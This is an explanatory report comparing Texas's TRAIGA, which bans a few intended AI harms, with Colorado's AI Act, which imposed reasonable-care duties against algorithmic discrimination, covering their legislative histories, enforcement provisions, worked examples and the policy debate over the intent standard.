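# Texas's AI law (TRAIGA) and the Colorado AI Act as rival models for other states

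## How did Texas and Colorado come to write such different AI laws?

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) and the Colorado AI Act start from opposite ideas of when a company using artificial intelligence has done wrong. Texas enacted TRAIGA, House Bill 149, in June 2025. It forbids a short list of harmful uses, and its ban on discrimination covers only companies that intend to discriminate unlawfully. Colorado's law, Senate Bill 24-205 of May 2024, would have required companies to take reasonable care that AI did not discriminate in important decisions, even unintentionally. Legislators, lawyers and advocates have argued since then over which approach other states should copy, and supporters of the Texas law offer it as the light-touch option, above all for Republican-led states. Colorado replaced its law in May 2026, before it took effect.

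Both laws distinguish developers, such as a firm that builds software for screening job applicants, from deployers, such as an employer that uses the software. The Colorado act focused mainly on "consequential decisions", those that significantly affect a person's access to work, housing, credit, health care, education and the like. A system that made such a decision, or was a substantial factor in making it, counted as "high-risk", and most of the act's duties applied only to high-risk systems.

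If an employer chooses the screening software because it turns away women far more often than men, that is intentional discrimination. If nobody wanted that result and the software learned it from the records of a mostly male workforce, lawyers call it disparate impact, which means a worse outcome for a protected group regardless of intent. American law has long recognised both. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer could violate federal employment law, even without a discriminatory purpose, by using tests that disproportionately excluded Black workers and had no demonstrated connection to the job. Disparate impact is the likelier case with software that learns from past records, which is why so much of the dispute between the two models is about intent.

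States are writing these rules because Congress has passed no general AI statute, and a state may legislate on most subjects until federal law overrides it. About sixty state legislators gave this reason in an open letter published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) in late 2024. They expected Congress to do nothing and pointed to data privacy, where the last major federal law dated from 1998 and protected only children. The signatories included the sponsors of the Colorado and Texas bills.

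### One family of bills

Those two sponsors knew each other's work. Senator Robert Rodriguez, a Colorado Democrat, and Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Texas Republican, both sat on the steering committee of the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group. Senator James Maroney of Connecticut chaired the committee, which also included Delegate Michelle Maldonado of Virginia. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a think tank that gets over 90 per cent of its funding from the private sector, convened the group and described itself as a neutral facilitator. The group began with about 30 lawmakers, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections*. By October 2024 it had over 200, from more than 45 states.

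All four lawmakers introduced similar bills. Maldonado's failed in Virginia. Maroney wanted his bill to become a national template, and Rodriguez borrowed heavily from it, as Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill* reported.

Industry also influenced these bills, though how much is unclear. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, told The Colorado Sun (2024) that the Colorado bill basically originated in model legislation "written by an HR tech company". The company, Workday, responded that it had engaged with lawmakers in Connecticut and elsewhere but not in Colorado. Both statements can be true, because the Colorado text came largely from Connecticut.

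### Colorado goes first

Connecticut and Colorado had planned to act together. In May 2024, when the Colorado bill was close to its final votes, Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, threatened a veto, and Maroney's bill died without a vote in the lower chamber. Governor Jared Polis's administration was among those urging Rodriguez to settle for a task force in Colorado, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Rodriguez went ahead with his bill alone. It passed the Senate 28 to 7 and the House 41 to 22, with half a dozen House Democrats voting against it.

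Pressure on Polis came mostly from business groups that objected to the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked him to veto it, complaining that nobody had first studied which harms existing law failed to cover. The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, objected that the definition of AI could cover all software, and that people would appeal simply because they had been denied a loan or a job. The attorney general's office, by contrast, testified that the bill might contain too few guardrails.

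Polis, a Democrat and former internet entrepreneur, signed the act on 17 May 2024 "with reservations". He disliked its "complex compliance regime" and feared that a patchwork of state rules would hold back innovation and competition. He objected most sharply to the standard of liability. He wrote that laws against discrimination generally target intentional conduct, whereas this one worked by "regulating the results of AI system use, regardless of intent" (quoted in Colorado Newsline's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations*, 2024). He asked the legislature to reconsider that standard before the law took effect in 2026. His description of American civil-rights law gives little weight to *Griggs* and the disparate-impact law that followed from it, but Texas would depart from Colorado on this same question of intent ten months later.

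On 13 June 2024, less than four weeks after the signing, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez, the law's sponsor, promised to change it in a joint letter to the technology industry (State of Colorado, 2024). They undertook to narrow the definition of AI and to shift the burden from small deployers to developers. They also proposed to replace advance disclosure with "the traditional enforcement regime", in which the attorney general investigates after the fact. They did not offer to require proof of intent. Texas had not yet produced a bill, but on enforcement the three were already leaning towards the arrangement it later chose.

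### The Texas bill shrinks

Texas's first draft resembled Colorado's law. Capriglione's draft *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, released in October 2024, covered any "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavoured people because of race, sex, age and other characteristics, a phrase that also appears in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024). The Texas draft required developers, distributors and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from foreseeable discrimination. Developers had to give each deployer a written "High-Risk Report" on the system's limits, training data and known risks. Deployers had to complete an impact assessment twice a year and after any substantial change to the system. If they learned that a system had discriminated or was likely to, they had ten days to notify the state and the people affected.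 The draft exempted small businesses.

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, attacked the draft that autumn in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He argued that rules on uses of AI make businesses document and justify every new thing they do with a general-purpose tool. He suggested that an electrician who drafts bids with a chatbot might have to ask whether doing so affects a customer's "access to" a service, and write a report in case it does. The exemption for small businesses would have spared most electricians, which weakens his example.

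Ball made a stronger case against the list of banned uses. One clause prohibited any system "capable of inferring" a person's emotions without consent. Another prohibited systems capable of inferring sex, race or political opinions from biometric identifiers such as a recorded voice. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could hold spoken conversations, could do these things, so Texas would have outlawed a leading commercial model, apparently by accident. Ball also objected to the proposed Texas AI Council, which could have issued binding "standards for ethical artificial intelligence development and deployment." He thought this power would have let the council regulate nearly any use of AI by a company with ties to Texas.

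Ball traced the draft to the Future of Privacy Forum's working group, but in February 2025 the Forum denied any role in the Texas bill and said that Capriglione had crafted it with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a well-known conservative group. The Forum then withdrew its support for the working group, saying that misperceptions about the group were damaging the Forum's reputation for neutrality. The shared wording and Capriglione's seat on the steering committee make it hard to doubt that the Texas draft was related to Colorado's law, but they do not show that the Forum's staff wrote any of the text. If the Forum's account is right, a conservative think tank helped shape the bill while it still resembled Colorado's, so the split between the two states was not simply partisan at the start.

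Capriglione made some concessions when he filed the bill as HB 1709 on 23 December 2024. AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2024), an archived copy of the bill, shows that it required impact assessments once a year instead of twice. The bill dropped the word "impact" from the definition of discrimination, which now covered "unlawful discrimination" under existing state or federal law, so disparate impact counted only where another statute already recognised it. The October draft had classed a system as high-risk if it was a contributing factor in a consequential decision, but under HB 1709 the system had to weigh more heavily than any other factor. The bill kept the duty of reasonable care and the high-risk category.

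They did not survive the next rewrite. On 14 March 2025 Capriglione, in the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* as he refiled it under the number HB 149, made four large cuts:

- The high-risk category disappeared, and with it the duty of care that applied to such systems.
- Deployers no longer had to carry out impact assessments.
- Discrimination now required intent, and disparate impact alone could not prove it.
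- The council lost the power to make binding rules and kept only an advisory role.

Capriglione also dropped the bans on inferring emotions and personal attributes, along with the exemption for small businesses, which mattered less once the paperwork requirements were removed. He added a ban on political viewpoint discrimination by AI systems and online platforms, and kept a right for consumers to appeal harmful AI decisions and have them explained. Neither provision is in the enacted law.

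Ball was one of many who wanted the bill cut. HB 1709 met "aggressive pushback from the tech industry and free-market groups", according to *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate* (2025), from the Transparency Coalition (TCAI), an advocacy group. Bloomberg Government's *Texas Gov. Abbott Signs AI Measure to Prevent Potential Abuse* (2025) reported that Capriglione's fellow Republicans called the Colorado language too restrictive. Federal policy was moving in the same direction. *Texas Two-Step* (2025), from the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, noted that the new intent rule matched a recent Justice Department directive to narrow the use of disparate-impact theories. Capriglione told IAPP that he had not wanted to be "overburdensome" and that he had been "listening to industry". None of these accounts ties a particular cut to a particular objector, so the safest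 reading is that the bill was cut in response to general pressure from the right and from business, with Ball supplying some of the most detailed arguments.

The cuts did not satisfy everyone who had asked for them. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wanted the governor to veto even the narrow bill, and Texas Policy Research, which published *National AI Report Raises Concerns About Texas HB 149*, recommended a no vote unless legislators amended it substantially. But the president of EFF-Austin, a digital-rights group, praised the bill for its attention to "real harms", according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025).

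The official justification for the bill changed less than its provisions did. On 20 May 2025, the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) still cited testimony that unchecked AI systems "may inadvertently compromise data privacy, perpetuate bias, or make erroneous decisions", even though the bill's intent standard does not cover inadvertent bias.

The committee, which Capriglione chaired, heard HB 149 and left it pending, and at the end of March Fisher Phillips judged that AI regulation might be dead for the session. But the committee soon approved a revised text unanimously, and the House passed the bill on 23 April by 146 votes to 3. The Senate amended it and passed it on 23 May by 31 to 0. A week later the House accepted the Senate's changes by 121 to 17, according to the certificate at the end of the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance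 Act*.

### The federal moratorium

By then it was doubtful whether any state AI law would be enforceable. In May 2025 Republicans in Congress had added a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI laws to their budget bill. Under a later version, states that regulated AI would instead lose grants from a federal broadband programme, which had allocated $3.3 billion to Texas, according to Government Technology.

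Congress's proposed moratorium probably had little to do with the large cuts to Texas's bill. Capriglione said that he had filed the bill, and done most of the work on it, before the moratorium came up, and all four of those cuts were already in the March text. The moratorium could at most have influenced the later amendments. Robert Brown, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, thought that Texas might have scaled the bill back partly to placate Congress and head off a complete ban. He doubted that this would have helped, because he believed no version of the bill could have survived so broad a ban.

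The moratorium also put the two states' politicians on unexpected sides. Capriglione, a Republican, opposed it as vague and predicted "thousands of court cases". Polis, the Democrat who had signed the first broad state AI law, supported it, while Colorado's attorney general joined 39 others in opposing it, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

Governor Greg Abbott signed HB 149 on 22 June 2025, while Congress was still considering a moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. His message, at the front of the Office of the Texas Governor's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), contained no praise or argument for the bill. He wrote that he was signing "because it is unclear what federal law may ultimately say". If Congress did forbid state enforcement, he would instruct Texas agencies to do whatever was necessary to protect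 the state's federal funding. In other words, he was prepared to leave the new law unenforced. The US Senate struck the moratorium from the budget bill by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, and TRAIGA took effect on 1 January 2026.

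## What does each law require, and how would each treat the same case?

The two laws differ in timing as well as intent. Colorado's act would have imposed duties on companies before an AI system made decisions about people, whereas TRAIGA requires almost nothing of private companies in advance and penalises them afterwards.

### Colorado: duties before the decision

As signed, the Colorado General Assembly's SB 24-205, *Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), required both developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". That term included unintended discrimination, but unequal results alone were not enough, because the act covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact. The most natural reading of "unlawful" is that civil-rights law already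 prohibited the result.

The act treated a system as high-risk if it was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, meaning that its output assisted the decision and could alter the outcome. A system that produces a score for a manager to read before deciding would usually qualify. The act exempted a list of technologies, including spreadsheets, spell-checkers and some chatbots, but only if they were not a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The list did little more than reassure companies, because systems that met this condition would not have been high-risk anyway.

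Developers had to summarize a system's training data for deployers, disclose its known limitations, explain how they had tested it for discrimination, and provide instructions for using and monitoring it. They also had to publish a statement on the kinds of high-risk systems they sold and how they managed the risks. A developer who learned that a system had probably discriminated had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every known deployer. None of these disclosures had to include trade secrets.

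Deployers had the longer list. They had to:

- run a risk-management programme, judged against the framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, or against an equivalent;
- complete an impact assessment every year, and within 90 days of any substantial modification;
- check each system annually for discrimination;
- tell people, before the decision, that AI would play a substantial part in it;
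- after an adverse decision, give the reasons, the AI's contribution and the source of the data, and offer a chance to correct errors and to appeal, with human review if technically feasible;
- report any discrimination they discovered to the attorney general within 90 days.

A deployer with fewer than 50 employees could skip the programme, the assessments and the annual check if it did not train the system on its own data, used it as the developer intended, and passed on any comparable assessment the developer had supplied. It still had to use reasonable care, give notices and offer appeals. Insurers counted as compliant if they were subject to Colorado's separate statute on insurers' use of algorithms. Banks counted as compliant only if their regulators examined them under AI rules that were at least as strict as the act and required regular audits for bias. The act did not cover systems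 with federal approval, such as those cleared by the Food and Drug Administration.

Only the attorney general could enforce the act. He could demand a company's assessments without waiting for a complaint and write further rules. The act set no dollar penalty of its own but classed a violation as a deceptive trade practice, so existing consumer-protection law determined the amount. It did not guarantee companies time to fix a violation before a lawsuit. A company that met its obligations was presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could rebut that presumption. A company that broke the act had a defence if it found and cured the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise followed the NIST framework or an equivalent.

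### Texas: a short list of intended harms

The prohibitions in TRAIGA take up a few pages of the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), the chapter of the state code that contains them. These are the ones that bind private parties:

| Prohibited conduct | What the state must prove |
|---|---|
| Developing or deploying AI to incite self-harm, harm to others or crime | Intent |
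| Developing or deploying AI to impair a person's rights under the US Constitution | Sole intent |
| Developing or deploying AI to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class | Intent |
| Developing or distributing AI to produce or distribute child pornography or illegal sexual deepfakes | Sole intent |
| Developing or distributing AI that holds sexual text conversations while imitating a child | Intent |

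"Sole intent" is very hard to prove. A developer who sells an image generator for ordinary photo editing has another purpose, which gives it a defense to the deepfake charge even if many customers misuse the product. The ban on impairing constitutional rights is even narrower in practice, because most of those rights restrain governments and a private company can seldom violate them.

Robert Brown, the Latham & Watkins lawyer, told IAPP that each of the private-sector prohibitions requires intent. There appears to be one exception: a violation of Texas's older biometric-privacy statute now also counts as a violation of TRAIGA, and that statute depends on whether a company obtained consent before it captured a fingerprint, voiceprint or face scan. TRAIGA tightened the older statute by specifying that a photograph on the internet does not amount to consent unless the person put it there, and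 loosened it by letting companies use biometric data to train AI that does not identify particular individuals.

TRAIGA places more duties on government. State agencies must tell consumers when they are dealing with an AI system, even if that is obvious. Governmental entities may not use AI for social scoring, which means rating people's behaviour or characteristics in ways that lead to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment. They also may not use AI to identify individuals from biometric data or scraped images without consent if doing so would infringe a legal right. The definition of a governmental entity excludes public universities and hospital districts. Health care providers must disclose the use of AI in a patient's care by the first day of treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. TRAIGA requires no comparable notice from other private businesses.

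TRAIGA's ban on discrimination does not apply to insurers providing insurance, or to developers of the AI they use, if other statutes on unfair discrimination cover them. A federally insured bank satisfies the ban by complying with banking law, even if that law does not address AI. TRAIGA also overrides all city and county rules on the use of AI, so a Texas city could not adopt Colorado's approach.

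### Proving that someone meant it

Section 552.056 prohibits developing or deploying AI "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected class. The discrimination must already be illegal under another state or federal law, so the section outlaws nothing that was previously legal. It adds new penalties and a way to investigate the software's developer as well as its user.

Under the same section, a disparate impact is "not sufficient by itself" to demonstrate intent. The attorney general may still show a court that a tool rejects one group far more often, but must also have other evidence of intent, such as an email asking for fewer tenants of a certain race or a developer's choice of a variable because it stands in for race. Courts already reason this way in constitutional cases. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), the Supreme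 Court treated unequal impact as a starting point and looked for further evidence in the history of the challenged decision.

The hard case is a company that discovers the disparity and continues anyway. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), another constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose means acting because of the effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. TRAIGA does not define intent, and Texas courts could read the term more broadly. If they follow *Feeney*, a company that knows about the disparity but is indifferent to it does not violate section 552.056.

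### From a complaint to a penalty

TRAIGA requires the Texas attorney general to open an online complaint page by 1 September 2026. The attorney general can issue a civil investigative demand after a single complaint through that page. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, pointed out that this requires no reasonable suspicion. They imagined a Texan complaining that a chatbot censors users in violation of the First Amendment. The claim would probably fail, since the First Amendment restrains government, but both the chatbot's developer and the company offering it in Texas might have to answer a demand before anyone established that.

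The Texas attorney general may ask for a system's purpose, the data that went into it, its performance metrics, its known limitations and its safeguards. Nearly every item also appears in Colorado's impact assessment, some in almost the same words. Texas companies need not write any of this down in advance, but Ferraro and Saber, both lawyers who advise companies, recommended keeping the answers ready and up to date. A cautious company might therefore do much of the paperwork that Colorado requires.

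TRAIGA's complaint page is for consumers, and the law defines a "consumer" as a Texan acting in an individual or household context, excluding anyone acting in an employment context. A rejected tenant can therefore use the page, but a rejected job applicant arguably cannot, even though the law's ban on discrimination covers hiring software. Colorado's act defined every resident of the state as a consumer.

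If the attorney general concludes that a company has violated TRAIGA, he must send written notice and wait 60 days. The company escapes a lawsuit if within that time it cures the violation, documents the cure and changes its internal policies to prevent a repeat. Otherwise a court may impose:

- $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation, or for breaking a written promise that the company had cured one;
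- $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that cannot be cured;
- $2,000 to $40,000 for each day that a violation continues.

If a court finds a violation and the attorney general recommends further penalties, a state licensing agency may also suspend or revoke the company's licence and fine it up to $100,000. Private individuals cannot sue under TRAIGA.

Under the Texas law, a company is also not liable because somebody else used its system for a prohibited purpose, and the state cannot collect penalties over a system that nobody has deployed. A company has a defence if it discovered the violation through outside feedback, through testing, or by following state agencies' guidelines. Discovery through internal review also qualifies if the company substantially complies with NIST's risk profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. Ferraro and Saber treat compliance with the NIST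 framework as a separate defence, but in the statute it is only a condition for using the defence after internal review. Read literally, the Texas law does not require the company to have fixed the violation to use the defence, whereas Colorado's did.

Defendants are also presumed to have "used reasonable care as required under this chapter", but no other provision in the chapter requires reasonable care. The phrase looks like a remnant of the duty of care in HB 1709.

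Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* advised companies to adopt written policies stating their purpose in developing or using AI. Such policies would be useful evidence in any dispute about intent. Ferraro and Saber expected Texas to investigate many companies and punish few, and the law's structure supports that prediction.

### The sandbox and the council

Two other parts of TRAIGA are meant to encourage AI. Under one, the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2025), a company may test a system for up to 36 months, or longer for good cause, without licences or registrations that Texas would normally require. The company needs approval from the Department of Information Resources, which runs the state's technology programmes, and from any agency that would ordinarily regulate it. The application must describe the system, assess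 its likely effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, and include a plan for dealing with harm. Participants then report every quarter on performance, risks and user feedback.

The state cannot punish a sandbox participant for breaking a rule it has waived, but it can never waive TRAIGA's own prohibitions. Ferraro and Saber therefore called the sandbox a "shallow safe harbor". That description is fair as regards AI rules, but it understates what a start-up in a licensed trade might gain. A company testing an AI financial adviser, for example, could benefit considerably from three years without a state licence. A company selling software that needs no licence would gain very little, because TRAIGA imposes hardly any AI rules it could want relief from.

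The Texas Legislature's *Texas Artificial Intelligence Council* (2025) creates a seven-member council. The governor appoints three members and chooses the chair, while the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the House appoint two each. The council studies AI policy and trains state and local officials. It also looks for laws that impede innovation and for signs that technology companies have captured their regulators, and it reports to the legislature. It cannot issue binding rules or guidance, or overrule an agency.

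The complaint page and the sandbox both depend on legislative funding, because the act excuses state agencies from their mandatory duties in any year for which the legislature has not specifically funded those duties.

### A landlord's screening tool

Suppose a landlord with 60 employees buys a tool that recommends which rental applicants to accept. It recommends rejecting 40 per cent of Black applicants and 20 per cent of white ones. Neither the landlord nor the vendor intended this disparity, which the tool learned from old rental records.

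If Colorado's act had taken effect, the vendor would have had to use reasonable care in testing the tool for discrimination risks, and tell the landlord about its testing and the tool's limitations. The landlord would have had to assess the tool before relying on it, check it for discrimination each year, and tell applicants about it. The landlord would also have had to give each rejected applicant reasons and a chance to appeal. These duties don't guarantee that anyone would have noticed the gap, but a landlord who did the annual check honestly would have had to look for it.

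If the gap persisted, the attorney general would have had to show that the risk was foreseeable and that the landlord or vendor had not taken reasonable care, but not that anyone intended the gap. The two-to-one ratio alone would not have proved a violation, since the impact also had to be unlawful. But he could have sued over a missing assessment or notice without proving discrimination. With 40 employees instead of 60, the landlord could have avoided the assessment and the annual check, and the case would have depended much more on what the vendor did.

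Texas does not require either company to do anything beforehand. The landlord does not have to test the tool or tell applicants that it exists, which makes a complaint less likely. If an applicant does complain, the attorney general can demand the tool's metrics and known limitations, and may well find the disparity. But he also needs evidence that someone intended it. There is none in this case, so there is no violation to cure and no penalty.

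In both states, the rejected applicants can also sue under the federal Fair Housing Act, which prohibits racial discrimination in renting. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Act covers disparate impact. Broadly, the applicants must show that the tool causes the disparity. The landlord may answer that the tool serves a legitimate need, such as predicting unpaid rent, but the applicants can still win by showing that a less discriminatory method would serve that need. TRAIGA does not remove this right to sue. However, applicants in Texas may not know that software rejected them, and they must find the evidence without an impact assessment to request.

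Federal help with such cases is shrinking. In September 2025 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) decided to prioritize claims of intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. In January 2026 it proposed deleting its disparate-impact regulations, which since 2013 had set out what each side must prove (HUD, 2026). HUD still described that change as a proposal in August. By then it had also proposed deleting similar rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which cover federally assisted housing, according to *HUD Proposes to Eliminate Agency's Title VI Disparate Impact Regulations* (Williams, 2026).

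Deleting a regulation does not overturn the Supreme Court's reading of the statute. Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* concluded that the protection would survive but become harder to enforce. Some states intend to make up for this. Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, reported that fourteen state attorneys general had promised in September to keep enforcing civil-rights law in housing and other fields.

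### Capriglione's 5,000 homeowners

Capriglione has suggested that TRAIGA could be expensive for careless companies. He described to IAPP an insurer whose AI tool wrongly denies policies to 5,000 homeowners, and said the insurer could be liable for every denial. Penalties would then total $50 million to $60 million if the violations were curable, and $400 million to $1 billion if they were not.

The lower range is more plausible because an insurer can usually cure a wrongful denial by offering the policy, unless the applicant has already had an uninsured loss, such as a fire. Even the $50 million figure depends on treating each denial as a separate violation, which TRAIGA does not specify. Section 552.056 forbids developing or deploying a system with a certain intent, so the insurer could argue that one deployment is one violation, however many people it affected. The penalty would then be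 at most $200,000, plus any daily penalties.

The case would almost certainly not lead to a penalty under TRAIGA. The law does not prohibit mistakes like the tool's, so the insurer would have violated it only by deploying the tool in order to discriminate unlawfully. If there were evidence of that intent, the insurer would have 60 days to fix the problem, and Capriglione told IAPP that companies that do so will avoid penalties. The exemption for insurers is more decisive. Section 552.056 would not apply to this insurer even if it had acted deliberately, because deciding who gets a homeowner's policy is an insurance service and Texas insurance law already prohibits unfair discrimination.

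The homeowners would have to rely on insurance law, which is stricter than TRAIGA here. The Insurance Council of Texas, an industry group, objected to an early draft of the AI bill partly because customers could already sue insurers for unfair discrimination. Since January 2026, insurers have also had to report to the state at least quarterly on why they reject applications, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Texas insurers required to report reasons for cancellations and nonrenewals quarterly* (2025). These reports could reveal a faulty tool.

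The state's insurance regulator has since applied these laws to AI. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Commissioner's Bulletin # B-0003-26* (2026) warned that insurers' decisions must not be "inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious, or unfairly discriminatory", whatever tools they use. That standard covers honest errors like the one that affected Capriglione's homeowners. The department also expects a person to review and agree with every consequential AI decision before the insurer acts on it. Colorado's act would have required human review only on appeal, and only where technically feasible.

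## Should other states copy Texas?

Capriglione offered Texas as a "blueprint" for other states and nations when he was describing HB 1709, the broad bill he later abandoned, according to Reform Austin. He was more modest about its successor, HB 149. In April 2025, as that bill was passing the House, he told NY1 (2025) that similar frameworks had not got very far elsewhere and that he was "super excited that Texas can lead on this". The Texas Public Policy Foundation made the boldest claim that month. In *TPPF Celebrates Passage of HB 149 Out of the Texas House*, David Dunmoyer, who runs the foundation's technology campaign, called the bill a "light touch framework" and the product of years of work to make Texas "the nationwide model for AI policy". The Future of Privacy Forum says the foundation helped write the original bill.

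Law firms mostly described TRAIGA without recommending it. Skadden's *Texas Charts New Path on AI With Landmark Regulation* (2025) concluded in June that it "remains to be seen" whether other states would follow Texas and Colorado or regulate only narrower subjects such as deepfakes. Goodwin (2025) observed in July that red states were joining blue ones in regulating AI. Ferraro and Saber wrote that month that TRAIGA "may become a model for other jurisdictions", but they meant this as a forecast rather than a recommendation.

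### Banning the worst harms without the paperwork

Capriglione told IAPP in June 2025 that Colorado regulates high-risk uses of AI, whereas Texas tries to prevent and respond to harm from misuse. Dunmoyer told The Texas Tribune in May that the bill gave industry "clear rules of the road and protection against a litigious hellscape". On this view, a company with no bad purpose can read a short list of prohibitions and continue its business.

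The obvious objection is that most of what TRAIGA bans was already illegal. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute raised it against the first Texas draft in October 2024, in a post quoted in R Street's *Consumer group finds flaws in ‘woke’ Texas AI bill*. He wrote that discrimination was "already flatly illegal under Texas and federal statutes". His point applies even more strongly to the enacted law, because TRAIGA bans only discrimination that another statute already forbids.

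Supporters can answer that TRAIGA adds penalties and lets the attorney general question a system's developer as well as its user. How much that would help another state depends on the powers its attorney general already has. Texas's attorney general did not need an AI statute to win a settlement in September 2024 from an AI health care company over misleading claims about its products, a case that Ferraro and Saber mention. TRAIGA's rules on disclosure and social scoring by government agencies are newer and would be easier to copy. Capriglione told IAPP that restricting government was the easier part "because it's a public process".

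Kevin Welch, the EFF-Austin president who had praised the bill's attention to real harms, complained to The Texas Tribune that such laws often amount to "nice words and sentiments" unless citizens can sue. Dunmoyer responded by pointing to the online complaint page and the attorney general, whom he called "a new sheriff in Texas' digital town". Welch's criticism also applies to Colorado's act, which likewise left enforcement to the attorney general alone.

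Ann Baddour of Texas Appleseed, a public-interest group that did not oppose the bill, told senators in spring 2025 that regulators might not notice bad practices in the sandbox until the damage was done, according to Texas Scorecard. She suggested letting the new AI council examine participants. The enacted law relies on participants' own quarterly reports.

### Is intent the right test?

Governor Polis made the main argument for an intent test in 2024, when he objected that Colorado's act regulated results regardless of intent. The argument is appealing because a landlord who neither wanted a biased tool nor knew that it was biased does not seem like a wrongdoer.

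Capriglione told IAPP that much of TRAIGA was meant to stop businesses from *knowingly* deploying harmful systems. His statute may well be narrower than that, because if Texas courts follow *Feeney*, merely knowing about a disparity will not amount to intent.

The Transparency Coalition, in *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025), warned that intent would be "very hard to prove". The guide was discussing the ban on inciting self-harm and crime, but the problem is at least as bad for discrimination. A case that Attorney General Weiser cited in September 2025 helps to show why. In a speech, the Colorado Attorney General's Office's *Towards Effective AI Governance* (2025), he recalled that Citigroup had used tools without AI to discriminate against Armenian American credit applicants, whom it identified by surname. A federal regulator ordered the bank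 to pay $25.9 million for intentional discrimination. Somebody at Citigroup had to decide to single out those surnames. If a model had learned to reject the same people from old lending records, investigators might have found no such decision. (Weiser was making another point, that the law should target the harm whether or not AI caused it.)

Civil-rights, consumer and labour groups argued against relying on intent mainly by defending Colorado's law. S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Little tech braces for impact of state AI law patchwork* (2025) quotes a joint statement by Consumer Reports, the Colorado AFL-CIO, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the ACLU of Colorado and Towards Justice, which said that people "often have no recourse" when algorithms reject them using incorrect or biased information. Such rejections can happen without anyone intending harm.

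Opponents of liability for unintended results usually reply that it pushes companies to audit every use of AI in case one turns out badly. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer (2025) told a House subcommittee on 18 September that Congress should bar states from requiring bias audits and impact assessments. Under his proposal, states could still punish harmful uses afterwards, under laws that apply to everyone.

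Senator Rodriguez himself gave an example of the over-caution that Thierer fears. In Regulatory Oversight Podcast's *AI, Algorithms, and Accountability* (2026), he recalled a man who put photographs of medical equipment on his website, and whose lawyer had told him that the Colorado act covered him because it mentioned health care. Rodriguez replied, "No, because you're not discriminating." That answer would not have reassured a careful lawyer, because the act's duties applied to high-risk systems whether or not they discriminated. A better answer is that posting the photographs did not involve a decision about anyone's health care.

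Thierer's appeal to existing civil-rights law is sound, but Colorado relied on the same law to determine which unequal results were unlawful. American employers can already face disparate-impact claims over their hiring software, which gives them some reason to test it. Colorado would have also required them to check for unlawful results and to tell applicants about the software. Much of the dispute over intent is therefore about who must do that checking.

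### Why Colorado wanted companies to look first

Rodriguez argued that his law required companies to make an effort, not to be perfect. "It's really asking them to try," he said on the podcast in January 2026. He expected AI systems to make mistakes because they learn from bad data, and the act offered a defence to companies that found and fixed those mistakes. He meant the act to be a "chassis" of assessments and disclosures on which legislators could build specific rules for employment, finance and other industries. In May 2024 he offered it to other states as a "starting point", according to Pluribus News' *Colorado senator defends landmark AI law, open to refinements before 2026*.

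Representative Brianna Titone, another of the act's main sponsors, told Denver7 in 2025 that people should know when AI is making decisions about them and be able to "seek some kind of relief" from discrimination. Without notice, few people would know to complain. David Seligman, who directs the workers' and consumers' group Towards Justice, argued in ACLU of Colorado's *Coloradans Announce AI Sunshine Act to Protect Communities from Tech Discrimination* that people have a right to know which factors such decisions rely on. EPIC (2025), a privacy-rights group, urged Colorado's legislators that August to keep the act's protections, including impact assessments and individual rights.

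Opponents mostly cited the cost. Morgan Stevens of The App Association, a trade group for smaller technology companies, warned in the S&P article that if every state passed a law like Colorado's, small businesses could face "mountains of fees for potential missteps". Kara Lowe, who heads a Kansas City technology council, said that Garmin has a whole compliance team for privacy and AI, but not all companies can devote such resources to the work.

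Rodriguez asked on the podcast whether his bill's requirement for a risk assessment was onerous. Fellow guest David Stauss, a privacy lawyer who advises companies, said that businesses already do similar assessments under European and Colorado privacy law. Colorado's drafters had also dropped the idea of making companies file every assessment with the state, which would have needed staff to read them. Stauss also said that some companies write two assessments, one for the public and one protected by attorney-client privilege. This lowers the legal risk of looking for bias, but a regulator may see the less candid version.

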